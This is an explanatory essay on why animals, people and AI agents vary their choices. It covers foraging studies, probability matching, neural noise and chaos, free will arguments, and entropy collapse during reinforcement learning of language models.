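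Some mice then moved to a new rule under which every spot gave a reward with 75% probability. Circling would have earned as much with less effort, but they kept varying their choices. Mice that met this rule straight after the initial training mostly kept circling. Uncertain rewards alone therefore did not make mice variable, but mice that had been rewarded for variability didn't notice when it stopped being useful. Similarly, Tervo and colleagues' rats missed an easy source of food after playing a strong opponent. In both cases the animals varied their choices because variety itself earned rewards, so the experiments show that animals can adjust their variability but are weaker evidence that they use it to gather information.

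### Seabirds looking for food

If randomness helps animals search, variable foraging should be most useful where food is hard to predict. In *Albatrosses respond adaptively to climate variability by changing variance*, Patrick, Martin and colleagues (2021) studied how long black-browed albatrosses on the Kerguelen Islands spent on feeding trips over seven years. The variability of individual birds' trip lengths changed with the El Niño climate cycle, but their average trip length showed no detectable change. In poor conditions, younger birds and birds with higher fitness were more variable.

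While guarding small chicks, by contrast, birds were more variable in good conditions. Patrick and colleagues suggest that good conditions allow parents to alternate between trips to feed the chick and to feed themselves. A bird that strictly alternated between one-day and five-day trips would have a very high variance in trip length without any randomness.

The result was the opposite in kittiwakes, small gulls that feed at the sea surface. Schlener, Whelan and colleagues (2024) tested whether variable foraging is more profitable where patches of food are unpredictable, studying birds in Alaska over a period that included a record marine heatwave. In an earlier thesis on the same colony, *Consequences of individual variation in foraging behaviour in black-legged kittiwakes*, Schlener (2022) had reported that birds were more likely to raise a chick if their two tracked trips during incubation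 were more alike. Among successful birds, the lengths of the two trips had a correlation of 0.63.

Two trips are a poor measure of a bird's consistency. Consistency may also result from success, because a bird that has found a good patch will return to it, while one that hasn't must keep looking. The albatross study has a similar problem, since scattered food could make trips vary in length even if every bird searched in a fixed way. Testing whether variable search helps would require changing how birds search, or at least knowing what each bird found on its previous trip.

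### Choosing options as often as they pay

People often vary their choices even when they have little to learn. Suppose a green light appears on 70% of trials and a red one on the rest, in no particular order, and a person earns money for each correct prediction. Always predicting green is right 70% of the time. Many people instead predict green about 70% of the time and red about 30%, a habit called probability matching. As Koehler and James (2014), in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, show, this lowers their accuracy to

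0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

Exploration can't easily justify the loss, because the person sees the right answer whatever they predicted, so guessing red gives them no extra information.

The term "probability matching" can also mean choosing each option with the probability that it is the best one, as it does in *Collective Animal Behavior from Bayesian Estimation and Probability Matching*. Thompson sampling works this way. After a few hundred trials, a Thompson sampler would assign a probability close to 1 to green being the better prediction, so it would almost always choose green. Someone who matches the frequency of the lights would still predict red 30% of the time.

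Matching does not require a randomising strategy either. One simple rule is to repeat a prediction that was right and switch after one that was wrong. With two lights, this means always predicting the colour that just appeared. If green appears 70% of the time, the person predicts green 70% of the time, although the rule is deterministic. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* partly attributes matching to recency, the tendency to rely heavily on recent outcomes. This rule is the most extreme form of recency.

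Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, found that some people who matched seemed to use this shortcut. In one of their two experiments, those people had low working memory capacity. Other matchers seemed to be searching for a pattern in the sequence. They did worse than necessary when there was no pattern, but were more likely to find one when it existed. Someone who worked out a complete pattern would predict every light correctly, so their predictions would match the lights' frequencies exactly.

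Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, tested whether matching depends on looking for patterns. They told 120 students that a computer had drawn 40 marbles at random from a bag, returning each one before the next draw, and that 30 were one colour and 10 the other. Half the students saw the marbles one at a time, and the other half learnt only the totals. All of them then guessed the colours of 20 more draws, earning 50 cents for each correct guess. Half of each group guessed draw by draw, and the rest stated only how many times they would guess each colour. Students who saw only totals and answered only with totals had no way to find a pattern or use one.

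They matched just as much as the others. Across all conditions, 46 students matched exactly and 14 always chose the more common colour. With odds of three to one, matching would earn $6.25 on average, and always choosing the more common colour would earn $7.50. When Koehler and James later described both strategies, 18 of the 46 exact matchers ranked always choosing the more common colour as better. Koehler and James conclude that matching is usually an intuitive mistake. People expect 15 marbles of one colour and 5 of the other, and they answer accordingly without asking what would earn the most.

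This is strong evidence against the idea that people match only when they might find a pattern. But a lifetime of useful pattern-seeking may still help to make matching feel right. In their later review, Koehler and James acknowledge that people match less when a sequence looks more random, and regard this as the best evidence for the pattern-search account. They also point out that someone looking for a pattern could earn more by predicting the more common colour while looking. Schulze (2020) suggests that discussion also helps, because small groups can recognise matching as an error and abandon it, even when many members disagree at first.

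### Evolutionary explanations for matching

Matching could also be a habit that was useful under conditions unlike those in the laboratory. Shared risk may be one such condition, since the lineage in the 60/40 example grows fastest when its members match. *To maximize or randomize?* (Lo, Marlowe and Zhang, 2021) tested this explanation with a computer game in which people guessed the outcome of a lottery for real money. Participants often matched, and their tendency to randomise varied with the payoff scheme as the evolutionary models predict. A habit of copying expected frequencies would not obviously respond to payoffs in this way, so the result supports the shared-risk explanation, although people may adjust to payoffs for other reasons.

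The main difficulty with using shared risk to explain matching in the laboratory is that the results of guesses in a game add up within one person's lifetime. Good and bad luck largely cancel out, as in Haaland and colleagues' foraging example, so selection would favour always making the better guess. The explanation would work only if people used a rule suited to rare, decisive choices when making small, repeated ones.

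Competition for food provides another explanation, which doesn't depend on disasters. Suppose two patches produce 70 and 30 items of food an hour, and 100 animals share whatever their patch produces. If all of them go to the richer patch, each gets 0.7 items an hour, and the first to leave could have 30 to itself. If 70 are at the richer patch and 30 at the other, each gets one item an hour, so none has a reason to move. Biologists call this arrangement an ideal free distribution.

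How closely the numbers match the food depends on how much the animals get in one another's way. In the model that Seth uses in *The Ecology of Action Selection*, an animal's intake at a patch falls with the number of animals there raised to a power *m*. At equilibrium

*N*₁/*N*₂ = (*F*₁/*F*₂)^(1/*m*)

where *N* is the number of animals at each patch and *F* is the patch's share of the food. When *m* is 1, the animals match the food exactly. When *m* is 0.3, about 94% of them should be at the patch that produces 70% of the food, so weak competition favours something much closer to always choosing the better option.

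A group can fit an ideal free distribution without any individual matching probabilities, since seventy animals could always use one patch and thirty always use the other. Seth therefore simulated how individual foragers evolve. The animals ate two kinds of food, one that always restored their energy and one that did so only some of the time. Some populations evolved with each animal foraging alone, and others with three animals of the same genotype foraging together. Seth then tested evolved animals one at a time, with one item of each food at equal distances, and concluded that adaptation to competition can account for matching.

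An animal tested alone gains nothing by leaving the better food, so on this account its matching is left over from competition. The explanation would be more convincing if species that usually feed in groups matched more than solitary ones. Published work disagrees on how common matching is. *Collective Animal Behavior from Bayesian Estimation and Probability Matching* describes it as widespread from insects to humans, but uses the term to mean choosing each option with the probability that it is best. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* disputes that people and other primates match by default.

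## Where behavioural variability comes from, and whether it needs physical chance

Rats and mice can learn to make choices that look random, but we can't tell from the choices alone what produces the variation. The source might be chance events in nerve cells, accidents in brain growth, or a deterministic process that is too sensitive to small differences for anyone to predict.

### Chance in nerve cells and in growing brains

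A nerve cell sends out an electrical pulse when the voltage across its membrane rises far enough. That voltage depends on ion channels, which are pores that open and close at irregular moments, letting charged atoms through. At a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, an arriving pulse may release a packet of chemical that opens channels in the next cell. Glimcher (2004) reports in *Indeterminacy in Brain and Behavior* that the chance of a release can be as low as 20%, and that a signal may activate only one or two receptors of a given type.

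Glimcher also describes an experiment in which Mainen and Sejnowski recorded the changing voltage of a cell in a slice of brain tissue, cut the cell off from its neighbours, and then imposed the same voltage pattern on it repeatedly. The cell fired at the same moments every time. Since cells turn voltage into pulses so reliably, their irregular firing in a working brain must come from the signals they receive.

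Much of this chance averages out. If pulses reach 1,000 synapses at once and each has a 20% chance of releasing its chemical, about 200 will release it, give or take 13. But some synapses excite the receiving cell and others inhibit it. If 1,000 of each are active, their average effects cancel, leaving a random difference of about 18 releases one way or the other. That could determine whether a cell close to its threshold fires. *Willed action, free will, and the stochastic neurodynamics of decision-making* (Rolls, 2012) shows that random firing in a decision-making network before the options appear can influence which option the network settles on.

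Glimcher argues that events at synapses are small enough for quantum physics to govern many of them, which would make them truly undetermined. Weber (2005), in *Indeterminism in Neurobiology*, accepts that a single molecular event could change the outcome of a process in the brain, but argues that this does not establish indeterminism. For example, a channel may open because other molecules happened to strike it, and we cannot tell from the channel's irregular behaviour whether those collisions could have gone differently.

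Chance also affects the brain as it grows. Nerve fibres connect partly through accidental encounters, so genetically identical animals can have different wiring. This may be why the inbred flies that Kain and colleagues tested had different, lasting preferences for light and warmth. A lineage can benefit from such differences, but if an animal's wiring makes it always turn left, a predator that learns this can still easily predict its turns.

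Some variation arises anew with each choice. *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (Brembs, 2010) describes a test in which Seymour Benzer separated flies that had run towards a light from those that had not. When he tested the two groups again, the same percentage of each ran towards the light. The paper also describes experiments in which researchers removed leech nervous systems from the body and stimulated them with identical electrical pulses. The nervous systems sometimes produced the signals for swimming and sometimes those for crawling, although no unnoticed sight or smell could have reached them.

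### Deterministic rules that look random

Variation like this does not have to involve chance at all. Suppose an animal's brain holds a number *x* between 0 and 1, and updates it before each turn by the rule

*x*ₙ₊₁ = 4*x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ)

The animal turns left if the result is below 0.5 and right otherwise. If one animal starts at 0.3 and another at 0.3001, their numbers still differ by less than 0.01 after six updates. After twelve, they are 0.55 and 0.15, so the first animal turns right and the second turns left. Mathematicians call this sensitivity to small differences chaos.

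For almost any starting number, the turns have the same statistics as tosses of a fair coin. A predator that watched past turns would learn nothing about the next one, even if it knew the rule. To predict the next turn, it would have to measure *x* directly. Any measurement error roughly doubles with each update, so predicting ten more turns would require measuring *x* about 1,000 times more precisely.

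*Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* reports that a purely deterministic mechanism gave robots varied behaviour whose source an observer could not work out. In an animal, chaos and molecular chance could together produce varied behaviour, because a chaotic system amplifies small disturbances whatever their cause.

### Flies that turn without cues

In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007), Maye, Hsieh and colleagues tested whether random noise alone could explain spontaneous turning in fruit flies. They glued each fly to a small hook attached to a meter that measured how hard it tried to turn. Thirteen flies each flew on the spot for 30 minutes inside an evenly lit white cylinder, where turning changed nothing they could see. Two comparison groups of 13 flies each could control the movement of a single stripe or an even pattern on the wall.

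The flies in the blank cylinder kept making sharp attempts to turn. Maye and colleagues measured the intervals between these attempts and compared them with increasingly complex models of noise.

In the simplest model, attempts occur at random at a constant average rate, like the clicks of a Geiger counter. The flies had too many long intervals between attempts to fit this model. A model in which the rate varies at random could produce these long intervals, but in that model the order of the intervals doesn't matter. Maye and colleagues therefore shuffled each fly's intervals 1,000 times and calculated a measure of structure called the correlation dimension. Shuffled sequences rarely gave the same value as the original, so the order did matter. A third model, in which each random process sets the rate of the next, could link distant intervals, but not as strongly as in the flies.

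In the last test, Maye and colleagues used half of each record to predict the other half. Their predictions improved when they gave more weight to past moments that resembled the present one. This should help if the process is nonlinear, meaning that effects are not proportional to their causes, as in the rule for *x* above, but not if behaviour is a fixed sum of past influences plus noise. The improvement was slight for the intervals, but the forecasts were much better for the raw measurements of turning force.

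Maye and colleagues concluded that noise could not be the only source of the variation, and that an unstable nonlinear process in the brain contributed to it. They still expect some noise and acknowledge that the underlying process may be deterministic.

Maye and colleagues make a strong case against the particular noise models they tested. Their case for instability is weaker because it relies partly on a simulated controller that never quite matched the flies. When the controller's output resembled a fly's, it failed the test for nonlinearity, and when they made the controller unstable enough to pass, the resemblance was lost. Another kind of controller might have done better. A fly that tired during the half-hour would also produce intervals whose order mattered, without any special mechanism for being unpredictable.

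Spontaneous turning may also play only a small part in normal flight. *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila* (Censi, Straw and colleagues, 2013) found that a single feature of what a fly sees could explain 93% of its decisions to turn. But particular circuits seem to shape spontaneous movement. Brembs describes an experiment in which silencing some cells in the ellipsoid body, a structure deep in the fly's brain, changed the timing of its bouts of walking.

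### Why a good imitation of chance is enough

In the escape game, prey that flee left two thirds of the time survive 73% of attacks whatever the predator guesses. More exactly, this requires that

P(left | what the predator knows) = 2/3

The vertical bar means "given". An undetermined event in an ion channel could satisfy this condition, and so could a chaotic circuit whose state the predator can't observe. If the two mechanisms require equal resources to build and run, animals with one will leave as many offspring as animals with the other, and selection will not favour either.

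Computers routinely imitate chance in this way. A pseudo-random generator applies a fixed rule to a short number, called a seed, to produce a long sequence that looks random. *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) explains that some generators can produce sequences that no practical test can distinguish from truly random ones. The proof assumes that certain functions are easy to calculate but very hard to reverse, which the paper describes as widely believed but unproven.

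An experiment by Neuringer, which Glimcher reviews, illustrates how little we can learn from statistical tests about the source of variability. Neuringer asked people to type random sequences of 1s and 2s, and at first they did badly. After feedback on five statistical measures, nearly all produced sequences that were indistinguishable from a computer's on those measures. But the computer used a pseudo-random generator, so the sequences that served as the standard for randomness were produced deterministically.

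The philosopher Daniel Dennett applied the same reasoning to human decisions. In *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978), he proposed that undetermined events might influence which considerations come to mind when we deliberate. He then asked whether a deterministic process that only looked random would do just as well. The person would have the same thoughts and make the same choices, so it is hard to see what practical difference physical chance would make.

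### Opponents that can reconstruct the generator

Prey would survive only 47% of attacks, however, if the predator had worked out their pseudo-random generator, because it would then guess correctly every time. Bob Doyle raises this objection in *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, an article on his website, Information Philosopher. He argues that a fast enough computer could recover a pseudo-random rule from its output, but that nobody can do this with quantum events. This is why physical randomness is valuable for encrypting messages.

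How easily an opponent could do this depends on the generator. Suppose it has about a million possible hidden states. Each turn that the opponent observes rules out about half of the remaining states, so 20 turns would usually be enough to identify the right one. But the opponent would have to know the generator's rule and be able to check every state. Code-breakers may have the computing power and a large supply of messages, but a hawk lacks that computing power and rarely sees the same animal escape 20 times. Disturbances in the brain would also keep changing the hidden state.

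If a predator reconstructed the generator in one attack out of 10,000, and each animal faced one attack in its life, physical chance would improve survival by only about 0.004%. That is too small for selection to act on in a population with an effective size of 10,000, where the minimum is about 0.01%.

In an online post, *Free Will Theorem*, the artificial life researcher Russell Standish similarly argues that chaos is good enough to fool opponents in evolution, because none of them has the computing power to predict it. *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra* describes Standish's experiments with a simulated world where self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time. The programs seemed to become more complex when randomness came from physical irregularities in the computer's hardware instead of the usual pseudo-random generator, but Standish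 thought the difference was unlikely to be statistically significant. The simulation also used randomness to produce mutations, so it provides little evidence about choices.

Animals may well use physical chance even if they don't need it. Ion channels are already irregular, and suppressing that irregularity takes energy, so amplifying existing noise might be easier than evolving a separate generator. But chaotic circuits may also be easy to evolve, so this doesn't show which source animals use.

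### The case for true indeterminism

Some biologists have given physical chance a larger role. Fisher (1934), a founder of modern evolutionary theory, argued in *Indeterminism and Natural Selection* that determinism makes our experience of choosing hard to explain. He accepted that creatures that behaved as if they had purposes could evolve in a deterministic world. But if their feeling that they could act or refrain were an illusion with no effect on their behaviour, selection could not favour it, and its appearance in humans would be an accident. In an indeterministic world, he argued, planning and foresight could make a real difference to survival.

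The argument's weak point is its claim that the experience of choice would have no effect. A deterministic animal that represents two options as open and compares them will behave differently from one that doesn't. The comparison helps cause its choice, even if prior events made that choice inevitable. Selection could therefore favour the ability to compare options, and the feeling of choice might be part of that ability or a by-product of it.

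Glimcher argues that competition may have favoured behaviour that is truly undetermined in some situations. Games can reward unpredictable behaviour, and animals can adjust how unpredictable they are. In one experiment, pigeons pecked in almost perfectly random sequences when variety earned food, and in much more regular ones when it didn't. Synapses provide a source of chance, and a brain could let that chance affect behaviour or average it out, depending on how correlated its synapses' activity is.

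Glimcher acknowledges that the brain might instead block chance at the level of cells and calculate a pseudo-random substitute, and leaves the question open. Competition favours behaviour that rivals can't predict, whether or not it is truly random, so the evidence for true indeterminism would have to come from studies of the brain.

Brembs goes further, saying that deterministic behaviour can never be evolutionarily stable. One of his examples is the painted redstart, a bird that startles flies into jumping and then catches them against the bright sky. This shows that predictability can be dangerous, but a fly with a chaotic escape circuit would be both deterministic and hard to predict. Predictability is also not always a disadvantage, since the permanent hawks in Wolf and colleagues' model benefit from it.

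Brembs has a stronger case when he argues that brains control how much variability they produce. On this view, brains can amplify or dampen small disturbances, and it doesn't matter whether those disturbances are quantum events or ordinary heat. The geneticist Kevin Mitchell argued in 2023 that evolved agents use such variability as raw material for choice. In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (2025), a thesis Mitchell supervised, Potter develops a model of deliberation in which more than one action is physically possible and the agent has enough control to choose between them.

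### Would evolution have removed an undetermined will?

Libertarians about free will believe that we have it and that it requires some of our choices to be undetermined. The nest-site argument seems to count against this view. An animal whose undetermined choices fell on the bank or the reeds with equal probability, regardless of what each site yielded, would leave fewer offspring than one that always chose the bank.

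This is a good argument against a will that ignores reasons, at least where no opponent is trying to predict the choice. It does not work against two-stage accounts, in which chance supplies options or considerations and the agent then evaluates them. Brembs traces the idea to William James and notes its similarity to evolution, where mutation produces variants and selection sorts them. Fisher made a related comparison in 1934. Mutations make evolution possible without determining its direction, and he suggested that we should likewise call undetermined events creative only when taken in large numbers.

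In Dennett's example, Jones has offers from two universities, Chicago and Swarthmore. Jones thinks of six considerations, weighs them and chooses Swarthmore. A seventh would have changed the decision, but it comes to mind too late. Jones still chose for reasons, but if it was undetermined which considerations came to mind in time, nobody could have predicted the choice for certain, even knowing all of Jones's beliefs and desires.

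Chance in the first stage can be harmless or even useful. Suppose the values of the options are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that takes the first option that comes to mind gets 0.5 on average. An agent that thinks of three options at random and takes the best averages 0.75, and one that thinks of nine averages 0.9. The agent rejects bad options, so they lower the result only by taking up time.

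An agent can still lose by failing to think of a good option. An animal that failed to think of the bank in one breeding season out of ten would lose as many offspring as one that thought of it but picked the reeds by mistake equally often. Selection should therefore make important options come to mind reliably and leave the less obvious ones to chance. Dennett's model allows for this, since it requires only some of the considerations to be undetermined.

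Two-stage accounts show that an undetermined element in deliberation could have survived natural selection, but not that human choices actually are undetermined. A deterministic process that suggested equally varied options would lead to equally good choices, so selection would not favour physical chance over it.

### What remains unclear about responsibility

Whether chance makes Jones more responsible for the choice is a separate question. Two people with the same character and history might choose different jobs because only one happened to think of the seventh consideration in time, which neither of them controlled. Each evaluated the options according to a character that genes and upbringing had largely formed. Brembs accepts that randomness alone isn't enough for responsibility, since nobody blames a person for harm done by convulsions during a seizure.

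Libertarians have tried to locate chance where it would not undermine free will. McCall and Lowe place it in the whole process of deliberation rather than in a single act of choice. Balaguer, in *why there are no good arguments for determinism*, focuses on "torn" decisions, in which a person's reasons do not favour one option over the other, and argues that the right kind of indeterminacy in these decisions would guarantee that they were not random in the way that threatens freedom. Selection would have little effect on such decisions, because choosing between equally good options by chance does not lower fitness.

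In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) treats free will as a capacity for self-control that depends on neither determinism nor indeterminism. If that is right, physical chance adds nothing to Jones's responsibility. Libertarians who accept a two-stage account still have to explain why it would matter whether the seventh consideration was produced by an undetermined event or an unpredictable deterministic one.

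## When training makes artificial agents deterministic

Observers cannot tell from an animal's behaviour whether chance produced it, but programmers can inspect an artificial agent's strategy directly. The agent follows a policy, a rule that sets either an action or the probability of each possible action, based on what the agent observes. If the policy gives probabilities, a pseudo-random number generator usually picks the action.

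Programmers often train these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions and receives rewards, and actions that bring more reward than the agent's average become more probable. Suppose an agent can press a button that gives a reward of 3 or one that gives 2, and begins by pressing each half of the time. Its average reward is 2.5, so training makes the agent press the first button more often. The average then rises towards 3, but the first button's reward stays above it until the agent presses that button every time. Training therefore pushes the agent towards a deterministic policy, which is the best one here, as it was for the animal choosing between the bank and the reeds.

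### Why a deterministic policy is enough

The same conclusion holds for long sequences of decisions, as long as the task is a Markov decision process. In such a task, the agent always knows which state it is in. Its current state and action determine the expected reward and the probability of each next state, by rules that never change. If there are finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy does at least as well as every other policy.

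To see why, let *V*(*s*) be the total reward the agent can expect from state *s* onwards, with each step of delay reducing a reward's value by a factor *γ* below 1. The value of taking action *a* in that state is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)

where *R* is the immediate reward and *P* is the probability of moving to state *s*′. As with the nest sites, an agent that randomises in state *s* gets a weighted average of these values, so always taking the best action there is at least as good. This change can't make any other state worse, because it affects them only through later visits to *s*.

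The programmer can make this replacement in every state, recalculate the values and repeat. The process must stop, because there are finitely many deterministic policies (1,024 if there are ten states with two actions each). The final policy is at least as good as any other.

The theorem describes the finished policy, not how to find it. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues note in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the best policy is trivially deterministic, but an agent still has to explore while it learns.

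### When an agent can't tell two places apart

The theorem can fail if the agent doesn't know which state it is in. Suppose a robot is equally likely to start in either of two cells that look identical to it, with a goal between them. From the left cell it must move right, and from the right cell it must move left. If it moves the wrong way, it hits a wall and stays where it was.

A robot with no memory and a deterministic policy makes the same move in both cells, so it never reaches the goal from one of them. If it instead tosses a coin to choose each move, it reaches the goal in two moves on average from either cell. A robot that remembers its last move and alternates needs one move from one cell and two from the other, an average of 1.5.

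Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, use a similar example to show how much a memoryless agent can lose. Their agent moves between two states that look alike. In each state, one action earns a reward and takes the agent to the other state, while the other action incurs an equal penalty and leaves the agent where it is. The rewarding action differs between the two states. If the reward is 1 and *γ* is 0.9, the totals are as follows.

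| Policy | Total discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Best deterministic policy without memory | −8 at best |
| Coin toss at every step | 0 |
| Alternating between the two actions | 8 at worst |
| Seeing the true state | 10 |

The alternating agent is deterministic because its memory helps determine its action. More generally, if we treat everything an agent has observed and done as part of its state, the averaging argument applies again and the agent doesn't need randomness. The difficulty, as in bandit problems, is the number of possible histories. With two possible observations per step, there are more than a million sequences after 20 steps. Singh and colleagues considered randomising policies partly because methods that estimate the hidden state take a lot of computation and rely on strong assumptions about the environment.

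Chance is therefore a cheap substitute for memory in these tasks, as it was for Belkaid and colleagues' simulated learners.

### How language models lose entropy

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, its policy gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A base model has only learnt to continue existing text. Developers often train it further by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model produces several answers to a mathematical or programming problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more probable.

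Researchers track the spread of these probabilities with entropy, the measure that Moore and colleagues used for jerboas. For a choice between two tokens, entropy is 0.69 if the probabilities are equal, 0.33 if they are 90% and 10%, and 0.06 if they are 99% and 1%.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy fell sharply early in training when nothing was done to prevent it. They trained 11 openly available models from four families. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual improvement, Cui and colleagues report. The relation between a model's test score *R* and its entropy *H* closely followed the curve

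*R* = −*a*e^*H* + *b*

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. The term e^*H* has a simple meaning. For a model that chooses evenly among *n* tokens, it equals *n*, so we can think of it as the effective number of choices. The formula implies that each reduction in that number raises the score by a fixed amount until one choice is left. With invented values of 10 for *a* and 60 for *b*, the score would be 33 at an entropy of 1 and 44 at 0.5, and it could never exceed 50.

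Entropy falls because a model is usually more confident in correct answers than in incorrect ones. Suppose it gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. If training rewards the likelier token and raises its probability to 92%, entropy drops from 0.33 to 0.28. If training instead rewards the less likely token and raises its probability to 12%, entropy increases to 0.37. In general, entropy falls when an action's probability and its advantage (how much better than average it turned out) are positively correlated. Cui and colleagues found that this correlation stayed mostly positive throughout training.

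Some of the loss of entropy may come from the software. Petrenko and colleagues found that a common training method, GRPO, removed nearly 90% of a model's entropy. They also found that many training programs round probabilities in a way that holds back increases for rare tokens. When they corrected the rounding and used a more precise number format, a model trained with another method gained entropy on the same task, where it had previously lost it. They suggest that some reported collapses were artefacts of this kind.

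### Whether the loss does harm

A model that has found the right method should become more confident in it, so a fall in entropy isn't necessarily a problem. *Long-MDR* (2026), which describes the training of research agents, treats a sustained fall in entropy as premature collapse only if the reward has also stopped improving. The remedy is to go back to an earlier version of the model and resume training with more encouragement to explore.

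Petrenko and colleagues found that models which kept more entropy throughout training usually scored higher on tests. Training runs whose entropy differed only near the end scored about the same. We would expect this if randomness helps a model to learn but is of little use afterwards. The researchers also trained models on one kind of task and then on another, such as competition mathematics followed by operating apps. Models that had lost their entropy on the first task learnt the second poorly.

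These are correlations, and the evidence on cause is less clear. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some researchers have improved models by deliberately reducing their entropy, and questions whether entropy directly affects performance at all. The curve Cui and colleagues fitted describes only training without intervention. Their own methods raised both entropy and scores, which would not happen if the curve were a fixed law.

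### Entropy bonuses and other remedies

The traditional way to keep a policy random is to reward it for being random. Programmers add an entropy bonus to the objective, so that the agent maximises

expected reward + *βH*

where *β* sets the size of the bonus. This changes which policy is best. For a single choice, the best policy now takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the action's reward. With the two buttons that pay 3 and 2, the agent should press the better one 73% of the time if *β* is 1, and 98% of the time if *β* is 0.25. It gives up some reward in either case, so programmers who want the highest reward from the finished agent usually reduce the bonus as training goes on.

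Bonuses are hard to tune for language models because the vocabulary is so large. Suppose the right token earns a reward of 1, every other token earns nothing, and *β* is 0.1. The best policy picks the right token more than 99.99% of the time when there is one wrong token, but only 18% of the time when there are 100,000, because spreading probability over so many alternatives earns a large bonus. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar danger in training, where the bonus raises many near-zero probabilities and can push the model towards uniform noise. In a long chain of reasoning, such noise can spoil the answer at many different steps.

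Cui and colleagues found ordinary bonuses ineffective. They instead limited updates to the small fraction of tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy, either leaving those tokens out or penalising large changes to their probabilities. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the guide to their code, the penalty kept entropy more than ten times as high as in ordinary training. Average scores on seven mathematics tests rose from 38.6 to 40.6 for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 45.8 to 52.2 for one with 32 billion.

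Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, control entropy by choosing which answers the model learns from. If entropy is too low, their method discards the better-than-average answers, so the update mainly makes poor answers less likely and spreads probability over the alternatives. If entropy is too high, it discards the worse ones. This let them compare entropy schedules, and a slow, steady decline from a high starting level worked best. Models trained this way kept improving for up to four times as long.

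But more entropy is not always better. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, describes runs in which entropy stayed high but accuracy rose and fell with no overall trend. Like the young zebra finch, the model has to vary its behaviour and keep what works.

### One attempt or many

Whether a finished model should be random depends on how its users will judge it. Suppose method *a* solves 60% of problems, method *b* solves the other 40%, and nobody can tell in advance which method a problem needs. An agent that always uses *a* solves 60%. One that uses *a* with probability 0.6 and *b* with probability 0.4 solves

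0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

The random agent does worse when it gets one attempt per problem, but not when it can make several attempts and a program picks out any correct answer.

| Rule | One attempt | Two attempts | Four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use *a* | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Choose at random, 60/40 | 52% | 76% | 93% |
| Use *a* first, then *b* | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Repeating *a* gains nothing because all the attempts are at the same problem, so they succeed or fail together. Choosing randomly makes it likely that at least one attempt will use the right method. The best random mixture is 60/40 with two attempts and about 53/47 with four.

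The theorem about Markov decision processes still holds if we treat the whole set of attempts as one task. An agent that remembers what it has tried can work through the methods in order and solve every problem. Randomness is useful when each attempt is made without a record of the others, which is how people usually sample repeated answers from a language model.

Researchers measure this with pass@*k*, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is

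1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Standard training maximises pass@1, which is the average of *p*, the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt. But pass@*k* with large *k* depends heavily on problems the model rarely solves. If *p* is 2% for a problem, the model has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training reduces *p* to 0.01%, that chance falls to 2.5%, though pass@1 hardly changes.

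Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's answers to 25 problems it rarely solved, they found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them.

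Lower entropy explains only part of the difference. A setting called temperature lets users flatten a model's probabilities before each draw. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Over many attempts, the trained model then solved slightly more problems than before, but still fewer than the base model. Flattening makes every unlikely token more likely, including the useless ones, so it doesn't restore a particular method that training has almost eliminated.

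Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains how training could eliminate a method that works. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and training draws eight answers, all eight will be wrong 92% of the time. Training then does not directly reinforce the rare method, while updates from easier problems continue to change the policy. As a remedy, Zhou trained as usual on problems the base model solves at least once in eight attempts, and held the model close to its original policy on the rest. In three training runs, this improved results both with one attempt and with many.

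### Whether training adds new abilities

Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models they studied had no fundamentally new ways of reasoning and only used the base model's methods more reliably. Yuan and colleagues (2026) reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a fall in pass@256 can't establish this. A model that succeeds once in eight attempts is already almost certain to succeed at least once in 256, so most training can't raise pass@256 but can still lower it. Losses elsewhere may therefore hide new successes.

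Between the fifth and twentieth passes over its training problems, one model's pass@1 (its success rate on a single attempt) on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%. Its pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Yet early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. When Yuan and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight answers had been wrong, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

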